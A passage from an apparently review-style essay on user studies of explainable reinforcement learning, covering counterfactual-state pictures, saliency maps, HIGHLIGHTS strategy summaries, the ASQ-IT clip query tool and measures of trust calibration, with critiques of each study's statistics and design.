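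The group without the review gives better evidence about the futures themselves. Its members had a tree that contained all ten faults, at least ten minutes for each decision and a tutorial of half an hour or more, but they found less than one fault on average. Showing an agent's predictions to people who know the game is not enough for them to find the faults. A comparison group without the tree would not have helped, because the faults exist only in the agent's predictions, which that group would not have seen. A fair test of the tree would need a question that people can answer without it, such as when the agent is likely to lose.

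Even with the review, people missed three-quarters of the faults, and about four out of five of their reports matched no fault on the list. Khanna and colleagues blame the low scores partly on the two-hour sessions, which allowed up to 40 minutes for each of the two decisions. A full game can have 40 decisions. *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem of scale with a visual analytics tool that guides people through the review for agents in more complex environments.

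## Can people spot a defective agent or the cause of a failure?

Even with a structured review, people who searched the Tug of War agent's tree missed most of its ten faults. Other researchers have set easier problems, with one fault to find and a short list of possible answers. Most of their displays show counterfactual states rather than futures.

### An agent that cannot see its own ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues asked people which of two Space Invaders agents was defective. In this game, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind three barriers and shoots at approaching aliens. One agent was normal, but the researchers had trained the other with its own ship hidden from it.

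They tried several defects before settling on this one. When they hid half of the screen, the agent played only in the other half, which anyone would notice. When they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were anyway. No agent learned to play well without seeing the aliens. The agent that couldn't see its ship needed about three times as much training as the normal one, but its average score was almost the same.

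A generative neural network drew the altered screens. One part of it, the encoder, compresses a screen into 16 numbers, and training pushes it to leave out anything that would reveal what the agent is about to do. Another part, the generator, redraws the screen from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. If the probabilities change, the generator should therefore redraw only the things that matter to the agent's choice. To find suitable probabilities, the method searches a compressed version of the agent's internal state for

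z* = argmin ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

Here z₀ is the current internal state and π(z, a′) is the probability that the agent would take the other action, a′, in state z. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely.

The 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning, played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they studied 20 moments, ten per agent. For each moment, they saw the original screen, an altered screen in which the agent would supposedly act differently, and a map that highlighted the differences, and they ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. The software tallied the ticks in a chart, and participants answered the two questions again.

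Half of the participants saw altered screens generated by the network. The other half saw real screens, which a program found by searching 25 million recorded frames for one where the agent took a different action and its internal state was most similar to the current one.

| | Generated pictures (30 people) | Nearest real frames (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent, after the videos | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
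| Right agent, after the explanations | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
| Right agent and right defect, after the videos | 0 | 0 |
| Right agent and right defect, after the explanations | 18 (60%) | 5 (17%) |

Some of the paper's statistics are unreliable. The paper claims that both displays significantly helped people find the defective agent, but the count for the real frames fell, and the change was not significant (p = 0.14). It reports a p-value of one in a billion for the rise from 17 to 27. A test suited to repeated answers from the same people would still find that gain significant, but with a p-value between 0.002 and 0.02, depending on how many of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The comparison of 27 with 14 is more convincing (p is about 0.001), because both groups had the same practice, the same kind of chart and the same second chance to answer.

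The generated pictures helped people spot the defective agent because the ship never moved in that agent's pictures, while other objects did. The ship stayed still because its position had no effect on the agent's choices. After ten such pictures, a person's own chart would show few ticks for the ship. The nearest real frame often differed in many ways at once. It might have an extra alien on the far side of the screen or come from just after the game had reset. In one example the ship had moved, which hid the defect.

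Before seeing any explanation, nobody in either group named both the right agent and the right defect. Random guessing would have been right one time in eight, or for seven or eight of the 60 people, so people must have drawn wrong conclusions from the videos. One participant suspected that the agent couldn't see the barriers, because the barriers had more damage on the ship's side than on the aliens' side.

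The success of these pictures is rather surprising in light of later measurements. Huber and colleagues, who developed *GANterfactual-RL*, gave the altered screens back to the two agents. The normal agent took the intended action in only 18% of cases, and the defective one in 17%. With six possible actions, about 17% would be expected if the pictures had no systematic effect. The agents normally receive four successive frames, and the check used four copies of one frame, which removes all movement, but Huber and colleagues' own pictures got 70% and 53% on the same check. So for most of the pictures in Olson's study, the claim that the agent would act differently was probably false. People could still find the defect because they only had to notice which object never changed.

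The researchers also made the task easier than a real inspection would be. They told participants that one agent had faulty sensors and listed four things it might not see. They raised a training setting for the defective agent alone, to make the changes in its pictures easier to see. Someone inspecting an unknown agent wouldn't know to do this.

### Telling Pacman agents apart

Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether altered pictures could also help people understand an agent's strategy, for which it isn't enough to see which objects change. Their method sorts screens into "domains" according to what the agent does in them:

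A_i = {s : π(s) = a_i}

A_i is the set of all screens in which the agent takes action i. Explaining why Pacman didn't go right then means translating a "left" screen into a "right" screen, much as existing image-translation networks turn photos of horses into photos of zebras. The generator learns to minimise

L = L_adv + λ_cls L_cls + λ_rec L_rec

L_adv is high when the picture looks unlike the real game, L_cls when a classifier doesn't assign it to the desired action, and L_rec when translating the picture back fails to restore the original. The two λs are weights. The method needs no access to the agent's internals, but the classifier only imitates the agent, so it can assign a picture to the desired action even when the agent would act differently. Across three Pacman agents, the pictures produced the intended action in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 20% to 28% for Olson's method.

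One of the three agents earned the game's normal points, most of which come from eating blue ghosts, one earned points only for power pills, and one only for staying alive. For each agent, participants recruited on Mechanical Turk saw five important moments, chosen by a variant of HIGHLIGHTS, and the agent's action in each. Two of the three groups could also move a slider that gradually turned each screen into an altered one. Participants then chose up to two objects from a list of six that they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They got a point for choosing the right object and no wrong ones, and choosing Pacman as well didn't count against them.

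| | People | Average score (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Moments only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With pictures from Olson's method | 28 | 1.18 |
| With pictures from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

Someone who picked one object at random, other than Pacman, would average 0.6, so people who saw only the moments had learned little. People given the new pictures scored significantly higher than those given no pictures (p = 0.001) and those given the older method's pictures (p = 0.038), though these are one-tailed tests. People given the older method's pictures scored higher than the control group, although Huber and colleagues had expected those pictures to mislead people and lower their scores.

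Some of the gain may come from who remained in the study. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers removed nobody from the control group, two from the group with Olson's pictures and seven from the group with the new ones. One reason for removal was never looking at the altered pictures, which couldn't apply to the control group. The 23 people left in the new-picture group may therefore have been more diligent than the 30 in the control group. If the seven had stayed and scored 0.8 each, the new method's average would have been about 1.45, still well above the control group's but with a much smaller lead over the older method.

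The control was also weak because it consisted of 15 still images, and nobody in the study watched an agent play. In Towers and colleagues' later study, short clips of Ms. Pacman were the best way to reveal an agent's goal, so a few seconds of video might have done as well as the altered pictures.

Knowing an agent's strategy didn't help people choose an agent for a job. Participants compared each pair of agents and said which would score more points and which would survive longer. The groups did not differ significantly. The agent that avoided ghosts survived about 6,500 steps on average, nine times as long as either of the others, but scored the fewest points, 944 compared with 1,488 and 2,036. According to Huber and colleagues, people often assume that an agent that lives longer will score more. To answer correctly, participants needed to know how valuable blue ghosts are, which they can't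 learn from a picture of what would change the agent's next move.

The control group was significantly more satisfied than the group that saw Olson's pictures, and the new pictures didn't raise satisfaction above the control group's. Some participants complained about visual artefacts.

### What the agent expected to see

Singh and colleagues gave people a task closer to everyday troubleshooting, in which an agent fails because its environment has changed. Their agent makes coffee in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It gathers ingredients on a 15-by-15 grid and takes them to the right appliance. The recipes are odd (one ingredient is lava) so that people can't rely on what they know about coffee.

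The agent uses DreamerV3, a method that trains the policy inside a learned world model. That model runs forwards and estimates Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). Singh and colleagues trained a second model on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it estimates

Pr(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

which is the probability of each earlier state given the later state and the action that led there. Suppose somebody has moved the stove and the agent walks to the wrong place. The user says which action the agent should have taken. The forward model predicts the state that would have followed, and the reverse model works back from it to the state that should have come before. If the recordings always had the stove in its old position, the reverse model will draw it there, and the user can see what the agent was relying on.

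In an online experiment, 70 people watched a video of the agent failing in each of four kitchens. They also saw four snapshots from each run, one from the moment the agent first went wrong and three from random moments. For 37 of the 70, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then tried to identify the cause of each failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so random guessing would succeed 6% of the time.

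| What the researchers had done | With the pictures (37 people) | Without (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The effect is large and was significant in every kitchen. The pooled test understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 280 answers as independent when each person gave four. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, as in the earlier calculations, the 95% interval for the 38-point difference would run from about 25 to 52 points. The tests for single kitchens don't have this problem, because each person answered only once per kitchen.

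The people given pictures also reported a significantly lower mental workload, greater satisfaction and more trust. They took no longer than the others, averaging 3.55 minutes per kitchen compared with 3.68.

It is less clear what the result shows about explanations in general, because Singh and colleagues overfitted their agents on purpose. They trained each one in a single, unchanging kitchen so that any change would confuse it. A picture of what such an agent in effect expected is therefore close to a picture of the original kitchen, and participants could compare that picture with the altered kitchen to find the change. A plain photograph of the original kitchen might have worked as well as the reverse model's picture, but no group saw one. The control group received no explanation of any kind, and the participants with pictures had twice as many images to study.

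However, 84% of people identified a missing object when the recipe needed it, and 27% when it didn't. If they were only looking for differences, the two should have been equally easy to find. Perhaps people noticed that the non-essential object was gone but dismissed it because the agent could make coffee without it, or perhaps the world model rendered it poorly. Singh and colleagues note that world models tend to lose things that don't matter to the policy, although this object evidently did matter to the agent. People did worst when the agent depended on something irrelevant to its task, which is when they most needed an explanation.

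An agent trained in thousands of different kitchens wouldn't have one expected scene. The reverse model might then generate any of several plausible kitchens, and most of the differences from the real one would be irrelevant. The paper also doesn't report testing whether the agent would take the desired action in the pictured states. Singh and colleagues hope users can use the pictures to rearrange a room until the agent behaves as they wish, but their experiment only asked people to name the cause.

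### How the crash could have been avoided

An experiment with car crashes found no such benefit. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) starts from a crash on a simulated highway, goes back five steps and searches for a different sequence of actions that would have avoided it. Like RACCER, it is designed to exclude alternatives that the agent could never have reached, such as a left lane blocked by another car.

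The search begins with sequences similar to the original one and improves them over several rounds by recombining and mutating them, in the manner of biological evolution. It keeps only those that avoid the crash when every other car behaves exactly as it did. Among these, it prefers sequences that change few actions, and recent ones, and that still work if the traffic behaves differently:

S(A*) = P(no crash | actions A*, random traffic)

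The method found an alternative for 89% of 247 crashes, and the alternatives avoided the crash in 85% of reruns with different traffic. Simpler methods that changed a single action did worse. Changing the action at the moment HIGHLIGHTS rates most important prevented 23% of the crashes, while changing it when the agent was least certain prevented 53%.

In the user study, 60 people learned from ten crashes with explanations. Everyone saw which earlier action to change, but only one of the two groups also saw what the car should have done instead. Both groups then had to pick the action to change in new crashes without explanations, and say what should replace it. One of the ten test questions had a display error, which left nine.

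| | Action and replacement shown | Only the action shown |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right action | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Gave the right replacement | 17.0% | 18.5% |

If each group had 30 people, the gap in the top row is a single answer (115 correct out of 270, compared with 114). That row was unlikely to show a difference because both groups had learned from examples that marked the action to change. The question about the replacement is the better test because only one group had seen replacements, and that group, which had the fuller explanation, did slightly worse. Under the usual assumption about correlated answers, the 95% interval runs from about 12 points worse to 9 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. The experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation taught people anything, because it had no group without explanations. The paper doesn't report a chance level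 for either question.

The fuller explanations did make people more confident that they understood the agent (p = 0.034), and people rated them more useful, detailed and actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying. Towers and colleagues likewise found only a weak correlation between how confident people were about an agent's goal and how often they were right.

Gajcin and Dusparic blame the complexity of the task. In earlier studies, people saw one state at a time, but in this one they had to connect several states and actions with a later outcome. The researchers suspect that such explanations aren't enough on their own for non-experts, and they hope to test people who know reinforcement learning.

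The difference between the practice and test questions seems at least as important. Participants in the coffee experiment had a picture of the kitchen they were diagnosing, and the Space Invaders participants studied the same two agents that they later judged. The highway participants had to apply lessons from ten crashes to nine others, each with its own traffic. Braking two steps earlier may prevent a crash in one situation and cause one in another. The explanations also revealed little about the agent. ACTER sets all five actions, so its alternatives show what any driver could have done on that road, and a person could learn them all without discovering why this agent crashes.

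### Would a forward rollout help?

Counterfactual states have therefore helped people find an object that an agent ignores and a change that has confused it. Both results come from small studies of agents whose faults the researchers had built in. ACTER comes closest to testing a forward rollout, since it runs each alternative in the simulator, but the paper doesn't say that participants watched those runs. The search trees in the StarCraft studies show futures, but these are the agent's own predictions. *TalkToAgent* also produces forward rollouts, and one of its tests checked whether a language model had written the alternative policy correctly for ten questions. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people diagnose a fault by watching what-if rollouts of the agent.

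Singh and colleagues give a reason to expect little from a what-if rollout. A user who asks why the agent didn't go to the stove already knows what would have happened if it had. The user wants to know what deterred the agent, which a forward rollout doesn't show.

A what-if rollout could still narrow the search. If the program forces the correct step and the agent then makes the coffee without further trouble, the fault probably lies in that one situation; if the agent goes wrong again, the fault is more general. Changing the starting position might also have revealed that the Space Invaders agent couldn't see its ship. If two clips differed only in whether the ship started on the left or the right of the screen, the agent would begin with the same moves in both, even if those moves took the ship out from behind a barrier and into a bullet.

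## How well do saliency maps and strategy summaries do?

Saliency maps and strategy summaries are easier to make than what-if rollouts because neither requires running the agent from a situation it was never in. Rollouts are worth the extra work only if they help people more.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019; longer account 2020) tested saliency maps and reward bars with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The experiment used a strategy game in which the agent made 14 decisions, each time attacking an object in one of four quarters of the map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost them when it or its allies took damage. This experiment led researchers at Oregon State University to build their Tug of War agent.

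Participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. Three of the four groups then also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both as an explanation. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could only help participants predict later decisions, which makes this a fair test of forecasting. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

The explanations did not reliably improve people's predictions. Accuracy depended mostly on which of the agent's decisions people were predicting. For four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for improvement. For two others, every group scored 25% or less, because the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. No group got better during the session. Anderson and colleagues don't report a test of overall accuracy because they think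 pooling such different situations would cancel out any effects.

At three of the 14 decisions, people with both displays did worst and people with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues think the people with both had too much to take in. At one of these decisions, a person without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a person with both displays tried to weigh several factors and got it wrong. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups together. But by chance alone, the group with both displays would come last and the group with neither would come first at about one decision in 12, so three out of 14 is only weak evidence that the displays did harm.

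The explanations did better on another test, in which participants were asked at the end to describe how the agent made its decisions. Participants got 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tried to maximise its score, and the researchers made small adjustments for subtler points and for errors.

| Comparison of description scores | Difference, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
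| Both displays against neither | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who didn't | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who didn't | 0.31 | 0.086 |

(The differences follow from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.)

Of the three groups with explanations, only the one with both displays scored significantly higher than the group with neither. The gain from both is about the sum of the two separate gains, so this result doesn't mean that the displays work only in combination. With about 31 people per group, the study was likely to detect only differences of at least 0.7 standard deviations, more than the estimated effect of either display.

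The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which predicted penalties for hitting its allies even when it attacked an enemy. It had learned its values while still making random moves, some of which hit allies, and its forecasts still included those penalties after training ended. The eight people who noticed this had all seen the bars. A clip could hardly have shown it, because the trained agent seemed to attack allies only when it had no other option.

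The evidence for the saliency maps is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and 10 of them had seen the maps. If the maps made no difference, 10 or more of the 15 would still have seen them about 15% of the time.

People therefore learned something about what the agent valued without getting noticeably better at predicting what it would do. The dragon experiment showed the opposite pattern, so a good score on one of these tests is a poor guide to the score on the other.

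### What a saliency map leaves out

A saliency map doesn't show which action the agent chose or what happened afterwards, and a person needs both to forecast behaviour.

In the small grid from the beginning, the map for the agent in B2 would mark the pit, because removing the pit would raise the value of moving right from −11 to 8. A second agent might earn 10 points for entering the pit and nothing for reaching the exit. Its map would mark the pit too, because removing the pit would lower the value of moving right from 9 to −2. The first agent walks round the pit and the second walks into it, but a person who sees only that the pit is marked can't tell what either agent will do. A map could use different colours for increases and decreases, but the viewer would still have to work out what the agent will do.

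People tend to explain what a saliency map highlights with a story, such as that the agent is watching the pit in order to avoid it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed treating each story as a hypothesis and testing it by counterfactual reasoning. For example, if the agent is avoiding the pit, moving the pit should change its route. After applying this approach to three types of saliency map in Atari games, they concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it.

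On this view, people can use a saliency map to guess what matters to the agent, then test that guess with a what-if rollout from an altered state.

Saliency maps are most useful when an agent behaves well for a bad reason. Suppose a corner of the screen contained a mark that gave away the best move. An agent that had learned to read the mark would look excellent in every clip, and probably in what-if rollouts too, because they would also contain the mark. A saliency map would highlight the corner. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* used saliency maps to check whether agents were making decisions for the right reasons, and reported that the maps helped non-experts reason about the agents. A map might also have exposed the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship, because the ship would never have been highlighted.

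This use is narrower than forecasting because the viewer only needs to know that the agent depends on something it shouldn't or ignores something it should use.

### Choosing scenes by what is at stake

HIGHLIGHTS, the strategy-summary method of Amir and Amir, selects moments with a large gap between the agent's best and worst action values, such as the 18-point gap at B2 on the small grid. It keeps a fixed number of clips as the agent plays, replacing the clip with the smallest gap whenever a new moment has a larger one.

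The highest-scoring moments are often nearly the same. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that removes near-duplicates, compares a new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the higher-scoring of the two. Suppose three moments score 19, 18 and 7, and the first two are almost identical escapes from a ghost. With room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS would show both escapes, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would show the first escape and the moment that scored 7.

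The original 2018 test used three Ms. Pacman agents that had trained for different lengths of time, so one played well, one moderately and one badly. Participants saw summaries of two agents and picked the better player, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) recounts the results. In the first experiment, 40 people from Mechanical Turk saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, summaries of random moments, and summaries of the first moments the agent encountered. In the second, 48 other people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and from random moments.

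Participants made significantly better choices with both versions of HIGHLIGHTS than with the simpler summaries, and they preferred the HIGHLIGHTS versions. The version that avoids near-duplicates did best, especially on the hardest pair of agents. (In the later paper, this pair is the medium and good players in the text but the bad and medium players in a caption.) Random clips are the right control because they separate the benefit of choosing scenes from the benefit of simply watching the agent.

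However, HIGHLIGHTS can miss important moments because it relies on the agent's own estimates of what is at stake. In C3, one step below the pit, a well-trained agent would estimate a gap of 19 points between its best and worst moves. The agent that never explored row 3 of the grid might value every move there at about zero, which would make the gap about zero too. Even if that agent entered C3 during a recording, HIGHLIGHTS would probably skip the moment.

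Huber and colleagues ran into a related problem when they applied the method to neural networks playing the Atari version of the game. The agents had nine joystick actions, and two of the three agents hardly ever used some of them. The estimated values of those actions could be arbitrarily low, which made the worst action an unreliable point of comparison, so the researchers measured the gap between the best and second-best actions instead. But when the top two actions do nearly the same thing, as "left" and "up-left" often do, that gap is small no matter how much is at stake. On the small grid, this measure would give every square along the usual route a score of exactly 1, including the two beside the pit.

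### Better scenes or saliency maps?

Huber and colleagues used their adapted method to test whether people benefit more from well-chosen scenes or from saliency maps. They recruited 133 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw randomly chosen clips, and two saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group in each pair also saw a green saliency map laid over the video. Each summary had five clips of about three seconds.

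The three agents had learned from different rewards. One earned the game's normal points, one earned points only for power pills, and one earned normal points but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it. Participants described each agent's strategy and chose, from a list of six objects, up to three that mattered most to that strategy. They gained points for right objects and lost points for wrong ones. For each pair of agents, they also chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, and they earned a bonus if they picked the one that had scored more.

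| What people saw | Object score, all three agents | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |
| Guessing | – | 50% |

Without saliency maps, people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did significantly better on both tasks than people who saw random clips. The random-clip group chose the better agent barely more often than chance. With saliency maps, the difference between the two kinds of clips was large for the objects but not significant for the choice of agent.

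The saliency maps added little to well-chosen clips, and with random clips they may have lowered the object scores. The paper reports p = 0.965 for the drop from 1.50 to 0.73, but this is from a one-tailed test for improvement. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, which suggests harm but is not conclusive. The maps seemed to help people who saw random clips choose an agent, but this 11-point gain is also uncertain (one-tailed p = 0.062).

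The most encouraging result for saliency came from the written descriptions. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those who also had maps scored 2.13 on average and those without scored 1.50 (one-tailed p = 0.088). Most of the difference came from people writing that the agent focused on the area around Pacman. But the scoring gave a point for this observation with every agent, and the maps highlighted that area in green. People could earn these points by reporting what they saw, without understanding how the three strategies differed. The maps did not help them identify the agents' different goals.

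People may have got so little from the maps for several reasons. Most participants never mentioned the highlighting when they justified their answers, and some found it hard to follow in a moving image. In pilot studies, agents that had not yet learned which information was important spread their attention widely, and some people thought these agents were good because they seemed to be considering more information.

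Huber and colleagues also checked whether the maps depended on what the agent had learned, by scrambling its network one layer at a time, starting from the output. The maps did, but they depended too little on the final layers, which turn what the network has detected into a value for each action. As a result, the maps didn't distinguish well between actions, which is a serious limitation if the viewer wants to know why the agent went left instead of right.

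People who know more about AI may be able to use saliency maps better. In the agent comparison, 17 participants had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among them, the groups with saliency maps averaged 2.25 to 2.5 correct comparisons out of three, while the group with only the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips averaged 1.6. Each group had only four or five such people, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to run another experiment.

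### Summaries with reward bars

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two studies that used reward bars instead of saliency maps, one with the highway drivers described earlier and one with Pacman agents. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS scenes or scenes that the agent encountered often, with or without bars, and judged what each agent prioritised.

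The bars helped people identify the agents' priorities, and they helped more than the choice of scenes did. HIGHLIGHTS scenes helped in Pacman. When an agent's preferences differed only slightly, people did better with the bars and HIGHLIGHTS scenes together.

The bars worked even though the people who saw them got still pictures, while those without bars got short videos. The researchers used stills because each chart describes a single moment. This looks like the reverse of Towers and colleagues' result, in which video clips easily beat charts of expected reward. The labels probably explain the difference. The highway bars had names such as "change lane", and the questions were about the same kinds of reward, so a person could nearly read off the answer. Towers and colleagues' charts showed when rewards would arrive but not what they were for.

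The bars had a further advantage in the Pacman study. The size of each reward doesn't reveal what a Pacman agent prefers. An agent without special weights, for example, concentrates on normal pills, which are worth the least, because there are so many of them. The researchers determined the right answers by watching several full games and looking at the agents' action values. The bars showed those same values, split by kind of reward, so people who saw them had part of the evidence used to set the answers, while people who saw only videos had to infer the preferences from behaviour.

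The bars reveal an agent's priorities, which is what a developer wants. But the study is better evidence that people can read the bars than that they can use them to predict behaviour. Anderson's participants also learned from similar bars, yet had trouble predicting the agent's next move.

### Letting people search for clips

HIGHLIGHTS chooses scenes for the viewer, who may want to see something else. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let users describe the clips they want and find them in a library of recordings. On the simulated highway, a user picks conditions from drop-down menus for the start of the clip, the end and the stretch between, with 30,000 possible combinations. The program translates these into a formula. For clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and stays behind a car until it reaches lane 4, the formula is

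lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame on", and U means "until". The program reads the recordings forwards until it finds the end of a matching stretch, then backwards to find the beginning.

People without training in logic could use this query method. In a first study, the researchers analysed 38 people's answers to six four-option questions that asked them to match queries with videos or descriptions. About 90% got the right answer on four of the six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

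In the second study, 13 graduate students with some knowledge of AI tried to find a hidden fault in a driving agent. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, it followed a second policy and tried to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. They first practised on a different faulty agent. Then they watched two clips of the crashing car, suggested what might trigger the change, and used their tool to check. An answer could earn up to 3 points.

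| | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) | ASQ-IT (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right trigger among first hypotheses | 4 | 2 |
| Right trigger as final answer | 1 | 4 |
| Average score before checking | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Average videos watched while checking | 47 | 30 |

Rachum and colleagues cite this study as a warning about interactive explanations. They point out that people with ordinary summaries formed more correct first hypotheses, and that ASQ-IT's advantage appeared only after repeated checking. The counts in the table match both points, but they don't show that summaries are better for forming hypotheses. Both groups based their first hypotheses on the same two clips, before using their tools on the crashing car, so the summaries of that car can't have caused the difference.

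Practice with the earlier agent might have helped the summary users. Amitai and colleagues noticed that these users kept to the kinds of trigger they had seen in practice, while three ASQ-IT users suggested unrelated ones, such as the car's speed. The summary users also proposed more hypotheses each (1.8 compared with 1.25), and three of the four who were right listed the trigger along with something else. Chance could explain the differences between the groups too. Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.10 for first hypotheses and about 0.57 for final answers, so neither group's advantage is reliable.

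The session recordings are more informative than the scores. Three of the five summary users identified the right trigger, then replaced it with a broader one that was only partly right. They needed to see the car above another one in a different lane to decide between "above another car" and "above another car in lane 2", but they couldn't ask for that. One said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help "because I need to refute."

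An ASQ-IT user with the same two ideas searched for clips of the car above another one in lane 2, then in any lane, and then for clips of the car in lane 2 without that condition. Comparing the results let the user decide between the ideas. In the practice task, too, all eight ASQ-IT users found the trigger by testing the options on a list, whereas the summary users mostly had to rely on which option appeared most often in their clips.

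ASQ-IT still has the basic limitation of any collection of recordings. During practice, the same user asked for a difficult lane change to see whether the car could manage it or would crash. The researcher had to explain that the program returns only clips in which the car met the conditions. A rollout could have put the car in the starting position and shown what it did next, whether or not it reached the lane.

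### Comparisons with rollouts

Only a few experiments have compared these displays with rollouts. In Frost and colleagues' continuation test, people who saw what-if clips scored close to chance but still beat those who saw clips chosen by the agent's certainty. The best argument for rollouts over summaries is that summaries select from ordinary runs, and in this study none of those reached the test room. HIGHLIGHTS also selects from ordinary runs, so it would probably have done no better than the clips chosen by certainty.

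The case for rollouts is much weaker when ordinary recordings contain the relevant behaviour. COViz's 11-point lead over summary clips alone could be due to chance. Better selection of ordinary clips, without any forced moves, raised the share of people who chose the better Pacman agent by 16 points. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that selection matters more than adding what-if clips. But a fair test of rollouts has to compare them with well-chosen clips, because random ones are too easy to beat.

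No published experiment seems to have compared what-if rollouts with saliency maps on the same task. The clips that beat saliency maps in Towers and colleagues' study were recordings of ordinary play.

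## Do rollouts lead people to trust an agent as much as it deserves?

People can trust an agent too little as well as too much. A passenger who keeps taking the wheel from a self-driving car that drives well gets no benefit from the automation, while one who lets a car that drives badly continue may crash. A good display should raise trust in some agents and lower it in others, so researchers can't judge a display simply by whether trust went up.

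### Four things that researchers call trust

| What researchers measure | Example | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the agent | "This car is reliable", from 1 to 5 | How often the car drives well |
| Rating of the explanation | "These clips were helpful", from 1 to 5 | How much the clips improve people's judgments |
| Confidence in one's own answer | "I'm confident that this agent is trying to survive" | How often such answers are right |
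| Reliance | Letting the car drive | Whether the car drives better than the person would |

People can easily be confident in their predictions about an agent, and pleased with the explanation they were given, when they shouldn't trust the agent itself. For example, someone who correctly works out that a Ms. Pacman agent is trying to lose a life would be foolish to let it play for money. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which shows in what they do. It notes that researchers have paid more attention to perceived trust.

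### Average trust and calibrated trust

Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time and another 30%, and we measure trust by asking people how often they expect each agent to succeed. The calibration error is the average gap between trust and actual success:

error = (|trust₁ − success₁| + |trust₂ − success₂|) / 2

Here are some invented results for people who start out trusting both agents equally.

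| | Trust in the reliable agent | Trust in the unreliable agent | Average trust | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any display | 80% | 80% | 80% | 30 points |
| After an informative display | 85% | 35% | 60% | 5 |
| After a reassuring display | 95% | 95% | 95% | 35 |

The informative display lowers average trust by 20 points, even though it lets people judge both agents almost correctly. The reassuring display raises average trust but makes calibration worse, so anyone who compared only average trust would recommend the wrong display.

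Whether people should rely on an agent also depends on how well they could do the job themselves. If these people would succeed 60% of the time on their own, they should hand the job to the reliable agent and refuse the unreliable one. They would make both decisions correctly if they trusted the reliable agent at 61% and the unreliable one at 59%, but their calibration error would be 29 points, almost as bad as before any display. Researchers therefore need to measure both expectations and decisions, using agents of different quality. Madumal and colleagues, who found no significant effect on trust, used only one StarCraft agent.

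### A better and a worse driver

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. The policy trained for 10,000 iterations crashed about once every 700 time steps, and the one trained for 3,000 crashed about once every 640. The difference was small partly because many crashes were unavoidable for a car that could only steer, but the worse policy failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle.

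Sixty people from Mechanical Turk each judged both policies. One group watched a minute of ordinary driving by each. Another saw what each policy did in randomly chosen states, and a third saw what it did in ten critical states, where the choice of action matters most. The researchers scored each state by the gap between the best action and the average one:

C(s) = max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

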